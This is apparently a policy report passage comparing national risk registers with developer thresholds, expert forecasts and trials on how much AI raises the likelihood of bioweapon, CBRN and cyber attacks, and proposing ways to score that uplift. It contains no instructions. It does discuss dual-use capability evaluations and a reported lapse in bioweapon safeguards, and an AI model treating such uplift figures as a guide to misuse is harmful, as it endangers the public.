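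When the Swiss revised their scenarios, they considered the current effects of climate change and those they expect over the next five to ten years. The chapter on trends contains no similar statement about AI. Climate effects are easier to model, but the example shows that officials can account for a trend in individual scores.

### The assessments side by side

| | Ireland | Netherlands | Switzerland | Britain |
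|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2025 | By 2023, with a separate AI analysis in 2024 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Likelihood of an attack | Six percentage bands, period not stated | Position on a likelihood and impact diagram | Plausibility index from 1 to 5, no period | Five percentage bands over two years |
| How AI is recorded | Part of a chapter on technology | Separate analysis of AI's effects | Factor in the cyber file; long-term trend | Chronic risk that can worsen acute ones |
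| Related entry | Critical systems more vulnerable by 2027 because of AI: "realistic possibility" | Cyber threats, one of ten themes | Cyber attack: 2.57 billion francs in economic damage, plausibility on a chart | Cyber attack on water: 5–25%, moderate |

In the hypothetical attack on a water company, AI doubles the likelihood from 6% to 12% without changing the British band. The Irish rating would not change either if that assessment also covered two years, because both figures would be "highly unlikely". The Swiss index would rise only if experts raised one of its two ratings by a full point, which would add half a point to the index. None of the four countries publishes separate estimates with and without AI.

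Countries differ as much in which risks they assess as in the scales they use. FOCP dropped data centre failures from its latest edition because it considered them less critical than five years earlier. A few months later, British officials added cyber attacks on data centres to their register. Both decisions may suit the country concerned, but a company that runs data centres in both countries would get opposite signals about the risk.

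## Official figures beside those of developers and outside researchers

AI companies and outside researchers have published more than governments have about how much difference AI makes to an attack. The companies test how much their models could help an attacker, but mostly report whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. Outside researchers publish probabilities and sums of money. Their figures often cover the whole world and much larger disasters than those in the British register, so converting them to the register's time period removes only some of the differences.

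### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a technical report released with the model in September 2026, explains the company's two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

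Anthropic (2026) reported in its public model summaries that it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. In November it judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the lower threshold, but it assumes that its best models do and applies the safeguards.

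The judgement about the higher threshold relies partly on experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 5.5. They found that the model struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. These findings concern the model's abilities and don't measure how likely anyone is to use it for an attack.

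Anthropic came closest to estimating harm in its summary of Mythos 5.1, which called the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. It gave no percentage for the phrase, so an official could not convert it to a score. The rating also depends on the safeguards working. In August 2026, the company disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors are unlikely to be terrorists, so the extra risk may have been small, but a rating like "low" is too imprecise to measure the change.

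The thresholds can also change. Anthropic narrowed the higher one in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It used to cover models that could significantly help people make new weapons, and now covers only those that could substitute for scarce experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new threshold strictly harder to reach and criticised Anthropic for describing the change as a clarification.

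The next month, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the new threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models. It also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the definition of the old threshold. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the old threshold, but someone following only the ratings would have seen no change.

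Outsiders can check these judgements only in part. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic relies on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold more recent than one from May.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. AISI said the two models' success on its simulated company network supported that rating. Both the rating and the test assess what the models can do, not how likely an attack is.

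Some developers put numbers in their thresholds, usually for the amount of harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the companies' rules on hacking. They report that xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that OpenAI has dropped a numerical test it once used. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a probability of an attack or an expected number of deaths for its latest models.

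That is a reasonable choice for a company deciding whether to add safeguards, since it knows a lot about its model and little about terrorists. Governments know more about terrorists, but their published judgements don't supply the information the company lacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* defends the company's decision to block almost all biology questions at the model's launch. It cites the American threat assessment's judgement that advances in biotechnology "could" lead to new biological threats, which supports caution but doesn't help the company decide how much is needed.

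### A forecast of human-caused epidemics

The best-known outside estimate of AI's effect on biological risk comes from a 2025 survey, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate for 2028 was 0.3%.

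The participants then repeated the forecast for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some new level of ability by early 2026. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This is a conditional estimate, which applies only if the stated condition is met.

Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5% a year.

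There are good reasons not to take them literally. An expert who expected the result in 2032 may have assumed many other advances in AI by then. On learning that it had already happened, the expert might decide that the test was a poor guide to danger. A later survey suggests that forecasters did think something like this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people, taken some months after o3 had passed the test, that asked about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median forecast was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the second group was different and its question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, but these forecasters had plainly not moved to 1.5%.

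The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The median of 0.3% doesn't show this spread, so a minister who saw only that figure would think the experts knew more than they do.

The 2025 study was more useful on safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore thought these measures could remove most of the increase, which helps officials compare policies even if the percentages themselves are too high or too low.

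A separate model gives a similar increase for a narrower event. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, estimates that a specified amount of help from AI raises the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. The 12,000 is an average over many years, most of which would have no such deaths. Dividing it by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for the GovAI work.

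### The trial with 153 novices

Both estimates depend on how much AI helps people with little training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 that measured part of this. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials but gave no technical instruction.

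A randomized trial assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

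So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect. The top of the pooled range is more informative, because it suggests the models of mid-2025 did not make typical novices several times more likely to succeed.

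If novices like these caused every epidemic counted in the forecast's 0.3%, an uplift of 1.4 times would raise the yearly chance to about 0.4%, and the upper limit of 2.62 would raise it to about 0.8%. Both are well below 1.5%. The real effect of novices' uplift should be smaller, because accidents and trained scientists presumably account for much of the risk. But AI might also persuade more people to try, which a trial with recruited volunteers can't measure.

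Before seeing the results, the median participant in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants also gave a median forecast of 0.7% if a later trial were to find that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

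The trial is also relevant to Anthropic's lower threshold, which concerns people with a basic technical background. It has little relevance to the higher threshold, which concerns experts and new weapons, or to state weapons programmes. It is also not evidence about hacking, which doesn't require laboratory skills.

The release of newer models considerably limits how far the result applies. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and developers have released several generations since. Better models should reduce some of the difficulties. In the DNA assembly task, for instance, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

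Other difficulties came from a lack of manual skill, which better instructions from a model may not help much with. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that such tacit knowledge, usually learned by practice, is a weaker barrier than many safety assessments assume. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Risk assessments are mainly about people like him, and he was far more determined than a paid volunteer working four hours a day.

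The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may prove right, but many forecasters had also expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the virologists. The trial is good evidence against a large uplift for novices in the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

### Estimates of cyber damage in dollars

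For hacking, outside researchers have mostly estimated money instead of deaths. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk. The models range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. Each one multiplies four factors:

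expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Increases in the four factors multiply, as in an event tree, so if AI raised each factor by a quarter, the expected loss would be almost two and a half times as large. SaferAI's researchers found that no single factor drove the increase in every scenario.

The risk models use two public tests of hacking ability to represent what AI can do. An estimator is told, for example, that attackers have an AI that can solve a particular test problem, and then estimates their chance of getting through each stage of the attack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. The aim is to estimate how much expected damage a year an AI model with a given test score adds. That would be much more useful to a risk owner than a threshold or the NCSC's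 "almost certainly".

With the AI available in autumn 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for fraudulent emails. It fell for spying by top states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attributed the falls partly to how their estimators worked. Human experts had estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. Its answers tended to reflect an assumption that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and its ranges were too narrow.

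Where both humans and the AI model made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. Only nine of the 43 invited experts took part. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they are right, given how large the disagreement is. The method is still valuable because critics can see which factor to dispute. Expected losses were significantly higher in the models' case where AI can do every task in the two tests. After GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's network, that case is probably closer to the present than the 2025 case.

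GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, considers programs that spread between computers by themselves and destroy data. Its 2025 survey asked cyber security experts and forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write top-quality attack code. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The survey preceded the release of Claude Mythos, so participants did not know how quickly hacking ability would improve.

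*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) combines the two approaches to assess when a model is dangerous enough to restrict. It estimates the extra yearly harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and checks which release conditions would keep that harm below $1 billion, a threshold taken from legislation. The calculation starts from the harm that attacks would do without the model, for which the paper tries values of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion. It treats extra attacks as a fraction of existing ones, so an error in the starting figure would produce a roughly proportional error in the result.

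### The MIT survey

The largest probabilities come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts by the research group MIT FutureTech. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, and between rounds the experts could read each other's reasons and change their answers. For each of 24 areas of AI risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to late 2030.

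The experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in 18 of the 24 areas if organisations and governments take no further steps against AI risks. For the area closest to AI-enabled misuse, which covers cyber attacks and the development and use of weapons, they put the chance at 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, that estimate fell to 12%.

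A catastrophe in this survey doesn't have to kill anyone. According to the full scale published by MIT FutureTech, more than 1 million deaths would count, but so would a financial loss of $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent or a global loss of privacy. The experts had to use the most severe level that any kind of harm reached, so someone who answered 21% may have been thinking mainly of an expensive computer worm, and someone else of an engineered virus. The financial scale also has no level for an attack costing $50 billion, because "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion.

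The survey also reports averages, while the epidemic forecasts are medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%. A few very high estimates could therefore explain much of the difference between the MIT figures and the others.

Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the probabilities for the 18 areas, since one disaster could belong to several areas and the risks probably rise together. If the areas were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The researchers describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. They note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, 800 million deaths, estimated the risk by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

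### The figures side by side

These sources define "catastrophic" very differently. The definition starts above 100 deaths for xAI, above 1,000 in the British Cabinet Office's register, and above 1 million in the MIT survey. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example, and the definition in RAND's assessment for Congress starts at 10 million. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be catastrophic under the xAI and Cabinet Office definitions, but those deaths would count only as "severe" in the MIT survey. All of these definitions except Chin's also have a financial threshold, from $1 billion for xAI to $10 trillion for RAND.

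| Source | Event | Size of harm | Place | Period | Condition | Form of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British register, 2026 | Larger-scale CBRN attack | Catastrophic: over 1,000 deaths, or equivalent | Britain | Two years | None | Band: apparently under 0.2% |
| British register, 2026 | Cyber attack on a water company | Moderate: up to 200 deaths | Britain | Two years | None | Band: 5–25% |
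| NCSC, November 2026 | Ransomware attack on infrastructure with AI-powered malware | Not stated | Britain | By 2028 | None | Phrase: "highly likely" (80–90%) |
| US threat assessment, 2026 | AI aids weapons design or influences cyber operations | Not stated | Not stated | Mainly the coming year | None | Phrase with no percentage |
| DHS models | CBRN attack by terrorists | Deaths, injuries and costs | United States | Per year | None | Numbers, classified |
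| RAND for Congress, 2024 | Catastrophe involving AI | From 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | World | Next decade | None | "Deeply uncertain" |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 could help make a weapon | Not stated | Not applicable | Not applicable | Tested without product safeguards | Threshold: lower one treated as reached, higher one not |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could help hackers | Not stated | Not applicable | Not applicable | None | Threshold: "Critical" |
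| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | World | 2028 | For the higher figure, AI matches top virologists | Median: 0.3%, or 1.5% if the condition is met |
| Murray and colleagues | Nine kinds of cyber attack | Dollars | Set by type of target | Per year | Attackers have AI with a given test score | Expected loss |
| Saeri and colleagues | Harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyber attacks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or equivalent | World | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No new measures against AI risks | Average: 21% |

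No two rows describe the same event. Only sources outside government have published percentages that isolate AI's effect on an attack or epidemic, and those percentages are conditional. The official percentages are easier to use for planning because they have no conditions.

### Converting the estimates to the British scale

The periods can at least be matched by assuming that the yearly chance stays the same. Over two years, the epidemic forecast of 0.3% then becomes 1 − 0.997², or about 0.6%, and 1.5% becomes 1 − 0.985², or about 3.0%. These would score 2 and 3 on the British likelihood scale, so the AI condition raises the estimate by one band.

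| Estimate | As published | Per year | Over two years | British score for that percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, no condition | 0.3% a year | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 |
| Epidemic, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% a year | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3 |
| Epidemic, if AI helps half of non-experts but safeguards are strong | 0.4% a year | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Epidemic, later panel after the novice trial | 0.2% a year | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2 |
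| MIT survey, weapons and cyber attacks | 21% over five years | 4.6% | 9.0% | 4 |
| MIT survey, with pragmatic measures | 12% over five years | 2.5% | 5.0% | Border of 3 and 4 |

The last column shows only where each percentage would fall. The scores don't belong in the register because the estimates are for the whole world. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people could happen mostly in Asia or South America and barely reach Britain. Britain has a little under 1% of the world's population, so its proportional share of 100,000 deaths would be about 840, which is "significant" on the register's scale of deaths, one level below "catastrophic".

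An official also cannot simply multiply the world figure by Britain's share of the population, because epidemics cross borders and terrorists choose their targets. The British figure depends on what fraction of such epidemics would kill more than 1,000 people in Britain, and nobody has published an estimate of that fraction. If it were one in ten, the two-year chances would fall from 0.6% and 3.0% to 0.06% and 0.3%, which score 1 and 2. If it were half, they would fall to 0.3% and 1.5%, which score 2 and 3.

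Other differences work in the opposite direction. A release in London that killed 3,000 people would count as catastrophic in the register but would be too small to count in the forecast. The register's entry also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, which can't cause an epidemic. But it leaves out accidents, while Parry and colleagues counted laboratory leaks as human-caused. The register apparently puts the chance of a larger-scale CBRN attack below 0.2% over two years, and the experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.6%. Because these figures measure different things, they can't show that British officials are less worried than the experts.

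As with DHS's event trees, the increase due to AI is more useful than either percentage. In both examples above, the AI condition still moved the British figure up one band. An official who thought AI would affect attacks on Britain similarly could apply the experts' fivefold increase to the classified British percentage without accepting the 0.3% estimate. But forecasters did not raise their estimates to 1.5% when AI met the condition, so a fivefold increase is better used as a high case than a central one.

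## Why official assessments seldom give AI a number, and whether they should

Outside researchers have estimated how much AI raises the chance of an attack, but the British, American, Irish, Dutch and Swiss governments have published no percentages of their own. Officials rarely explain why, so readers have to infer some of the reasons from how officials assess other risks.

### Whether the cause of a disaster matters

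National risk assessments exist to help people plan, and planners deal mostly with consequences. A hospital without electricity needs generators whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent cut the power. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) quotes risk communication specialists David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who pointed out that different disasters often have very similar knock-on effects. They suggested starting from those effects and working backwards. The older method document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry similarly allowed officials to exclude a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one.

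Covid-19 is a good counterexample, because what responders needed depended greatly on which disease it was. In the 2017 register, officials gave pandemic influenza and other new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, 4 out of 5. They expected 20,000 to 750,000 deaths from influenza but no more than 100 from a new disease such as a coronavirus. By 18 November 2021, Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths with Covid-19 as a cause. This was well within the range for influenza, so the government had at least considered consequences on this scale. But planners had given influenza what the former minister Oliver Letwin called "monomaniacal attention", and the country stopped community testing in March 2020 for lack of capacity.

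An attack by AI agents might also need a different response from an accident such as a burst water main, because the agents could deliberately cause more damage after a repair. Engineers might have to remove the agents before restoring the water supply, while the same agents were active at four other companies.

Prevention depends even more on the cause. Mark Walport, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that officials used the national assessment fairly effectively for handling emergencies but only "variably" for decisions about prevention. Water tankers are useful whatever caused the water supply to fail, but stricter rules for AI developers are justified only if AI accounts for enough of the risk. The officials who write those rules therefore need an estimate of AI's share, even if emergency planners don't.

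### Whether there is enough evidence

RAND's researchers gave AI no figure largely because there is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Attackers also adapt to new defences, so a good estimate can soon become outdated. The Lords committee found that likelihood estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly for malicious risks. On the British scale, a tenfold range such as 0.6% to 6% spans three of the five likelihood bands.

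But British officials score attacks that have no such record. No chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack has killed more than 1,000 people in Britain, yet the register includes a likelihood for one. If a lack of past cases were reason enough to leave out AI's effect, it would also be reason to leave out the attack itself.

The speed of change is a better reason to hesitate. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that it was "a significant blind spot" to overlook a risk's "velocity", meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely, and they wanted officials to assess this too. Under the older method, officials could put a risk under review if they had too little evidence to assess it. That is sensible for slow-changing dangers, but AI could change a threat considerably before there is enough evidence to end the review. It is better to make a rough estimate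 of a fast-moving risk and revise it often.

### Whether AI would count the same harm twice

A separate entry for AI would count some harm twice, because the water, hospital and biological entries already include it. Officials can avoid this by recording AI's contribution within each entry and never adding those contributions to the total. For the invented attack on a water company, they could write that the likelihood is 12% and would be 6% without AI.

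Attacks that happen together are harder to account for. The older method document distinguishes "linked" risks, such as storms and floods, which share a cause or cause one another, from "compound" risks, which make one another worse without a shared cause, as heavy snow and a fuel shortage can. Officials listed these connections but scored only single events.

AI could easily be a shared cause of attacks that a risk register lists separately. Suppose attacks on water, electricity and hospitals each have a 10% chance of succeeding over two years. If they are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.1%. But if all three depend on whether criminals obtain one particular AI model, and criminals who have it can defeat all three sets of defences, the chance is close to 10%. The register's three entries would look the same in both cases. A separate scenario for simultaneous attacks would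 show the difference, and it would not double count because no existing entry covers that event.

### Whether publication would help attackers

Some estimates are worth keeping secret. If the published likelihood of an attack with a particular nerve agent suddenly rose, a hostile state might conclude that British intelligence had discovered its programme. A figure for each water company would show criminals which to attack first. But a range for AI's effect on all cyber attacks against infrastructure would be of very little use to hostile states or criminals.

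The Lords committee, which had access to the "Official-Sensitive" version of the NSRA, called the secrecy around risk management "unacceptable and unnecessary". Local emergency planners, charities and businesses were struggling to get information they needed. The committee recommended that the government publish that version except where doing so would directly endanger national security. It found no evidence that telling people about risks makes them panic. The argument for openness is particularly strong for AI because water companies, hospitals and AI developers control many of the defences, and few of their staff can read a classified assessment.

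### Whether a figure would mislead

The forecast of up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease shows how misleading a number can be. The scenario behind it was far too mild, and the 2017 register included no worse scenario for a coronavirus. Very small probabilities are also easy to mishandle. The older NSRA method document gives a 1 in 100,000 chance as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small.

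Bands can mislead too. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a risk matrix, such as the register's chart, can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. The table shows how this could happen to two invented attacks on the British scale.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over two years | 6% | 4% |
| Deaths if it happens | 250 | 900 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 3 |
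| Impact score for deaths | 4 | 4 |
| Expected deaths over two years | 15 | 36 |

Attack A ranks higher on the matrix because it has the same impact score as attack B and a higher likelihood score, but attack B has more than twice as many expected deaths. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls such errors "risk inversion" and repeats Cox's example about fuel leaks. If AI had recently doubled the chance of attack B from 2% to 4%, the attack's score would have stayed at 3.

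Cox also calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. If the rarer risks are also the more severe ones, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its users would do better to choose at random. Many risks in a national register roughly follow that pattern. Still, Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind them, rather than abolishing them. Considering likelihood and impact separately, without combining them into one priority, should also prevent some of the worst errors.

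The Lords committee agreed that the NSRA's matrix "may be misleading", but for a different reason. Cox was concerned about the information lost when officials sort estimates into bands, while the committee doubted the estimates themselves. Publishing a range beside each score would help with both problems. If attack A had a range of 2% to 18% and attack B a range of 1% to 12%, readers would see that nobody knows which is more likely.

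### What numbers would be good for

A number is most useful for deciding what to spend money on, and for that ministers need to know how much harm each pound would prevent. The UK government's early factsheet *National Security Risk Assessment* explains that a high-priority risk doesn't automatically get more money, because some defences cost more than others and some are already well funded. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, likewise warned ministers not to judge how much attention a risk deserves directly from its position on the matrix.

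Suppose two programmes cost the same. One gives hospitals backup computer systems, which cuts the chance of a £500 million cyber attack over two years from 12% to 10%. That saves an expected £10 million. The other screens orders for genetic material, which cuts the chance of a £30 billion engineered outbreak by a quarter. If the outbreak has a 0.1% chance without screening, the programme saves an expected £7.5 million, and the hospital systems should be funded first. If AI has raised that chance to 0.4%, screening saves £30 million and should be funded first instead.

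These figures are invented, but they show why it isn't enough to say that AI "could" increase the risk. Officials may not need a precise estimate, though. In this example, screening becomes the better choice once the chance of an outbreak passes about 0.13%, so experts would only have to judge whether the chance is above or below that.

Numbers also make it possible to check forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Read as 85%, the NCSC's forecast of a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware will score 0.02 if the attack happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. Scores over dozens of forecasts would show whether the analysts' percentages are reliable.

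Scoring forecasts against what happens works badly for catastrophes. If one expert gives an epidemic a 0.1% chance in the next year and another gives it 1%, both will score almost perfectly if no epidemic occurs, although their forecasts differ tenfold. Officials could instead ask for forecasts of more common events that would precede a catastrophe. For example, they could ask how many serious near misses companies will report next year, or whether an open-weight model will break into AISI's Zero Energy network by July 2027.

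A third benefit would be earlier warning. Even if a score had not changed, the responsible department could tell the public that the likelihood had risen by about half since the previous edition, without disclosing either figure.

An official estimate would also help ministers question AI companies. Anthropic called the catastrophic chemical and biological risk from one of its models "low but not negligible", and a minister without a figure can only accept or reject that description. With their own estimate, officials could ask whether the company had assumed fewer attackers, a less capable model or more reliable safeguards. The comparison would prove little if officials had copied the company's test results, so the government would need some evidence of its own. AISI can supply part of it by testing models, and the intelligence agencies know more than any company about who wants to carry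 out an attack.

### Three reviews of the British method

Three outside reviews have examined how Britain assesses national risks. None was mainly about AI, but several of their criticisms apply to it.

Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the NSRA, described it in evidence to the UK Parliament as "scientifically rigorous". The Lords committee concluded in December 2021 that it was not rigorous enough to justify the government's confidence in it. The committee wanted officials to look five years ahead and reassess risks every year, or more often for those changing fastest. It also asked for several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and for scenarios in which one failure leads to others.

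The Cabinet Office had by then commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 assessment (*National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*). When it announced the published version, the Royal Academy of Engineering (2023) said engineering techniques could help with designing scenarios and exploring how risks depend on one another. Those techniques would suit AI as a shared cause of several risks, since engineers routinely look for a single fault that could disable several systems.

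In its response to the Lords, the UK government agreed with the "spirit" of the report, accepted many of its recommendations and promised to consider others. In Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a minister told the Lords that both reviews had informed changes to the new classified assessment. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023), the Academy's findings also influenced that year's public register.

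Officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years and update individual risks more often, much as the committee had requested. But they kept the two-year period for attacks, which is defensible for AI because a five-year forecast of hackers' abilities would be little better than a guess.

The third review was the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024). According to a summary by REHIS, a Scottish body for environmental health, its findings include "a flawed approach to risk assessment". The Inquiry recommended moving away from reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios towards a wider range, much as the Lords committee had almost three years earlier. The UK government replied that it had strengthened the national assessment and brought in more external challenge. Yet its new entry for a cyber attack on water, published in July 2026, still has a single scenario and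 a single score.

The National Audit Office's *Risk management in government*, published on 18 November 2026, suggests that better methods would not be enough. It looked at risk management across central government, not specifically at the NSRA, and found that many public bodies had improved, but mostly in their tools, frameworks and processes. Bodies still varied widely in how far they used risk management to make decisions, dealt with risks that cross organisational boundaries and responded to emerging threats. AI-enabled misuse is an emerging threat that crosses many boundaries, so it is the sort of risk that the weaker bodies would handle badly. Similarly, few of the relevant American response plans had directly used officials' models of CBRN attacks. A probability for AI-enabled misuse would be another tool, and it would be worth the effort only if a department tied it to a decision,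 such as whether to fund screening.

### Proposals between a single figure and none

The simplest compromise is to publish a range with a level of confidence. British intelligence analysts already state likelihood and confidence separately, and an entry in the register could read "0.2% to 2% over two years; AI has raised the likelihood between 1.2 and 4 times; low confidence". Readers would see that this is an estimate and not a measurement. The multiplier may be more useful than the probability, for the same reason as in DHS's event trees. Even a very wide range would be useful, because ministers would know to spend money on better evidence before committing to an expensive defence.

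Officials could also add AI variants to existing scenarios, as the recommendations of both the Lords committee and the Inquiry would allow. The older NSRA method recorded "key variations" of each risk, though officials scored only the main scenario. The ordinary version of the water attack might affect one company and have a 12% likelihood. A variant in which AI agents attack five companies at once might have a 1% likelihood and a much higher impact. With two scores, planners could see that the variant is less likely but needs many more tankers.

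The same method could also score chronic risks. Officials wrote the scenario as an increase over a set period, such as a rise in modern slavery. "AI doubles the number of serious attacks on infrastructure within two years" would fit this form, although investigators would have to establish which attacks AI had caused. The government has since abandoned this approach and would have to revive it.

The Lords committee proposed a second matrix that plots impact against vulnerability. It would suit AI because officials can test how well a water company withstands AI agents but can't test what a terrorist intends. They would still need to estimate likelihood, since attackers may have no interest in a highly vulnerable target. The committee also wanted officials to group risks that need similar responses, using a system devised by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn. Among other distinctions, Renn separates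 risks whose likelihood alone is uncertain from those whose impact is uncertain as well. An engineered pathogen probably belongs in the second group, for which a single point on a chart is least informative.

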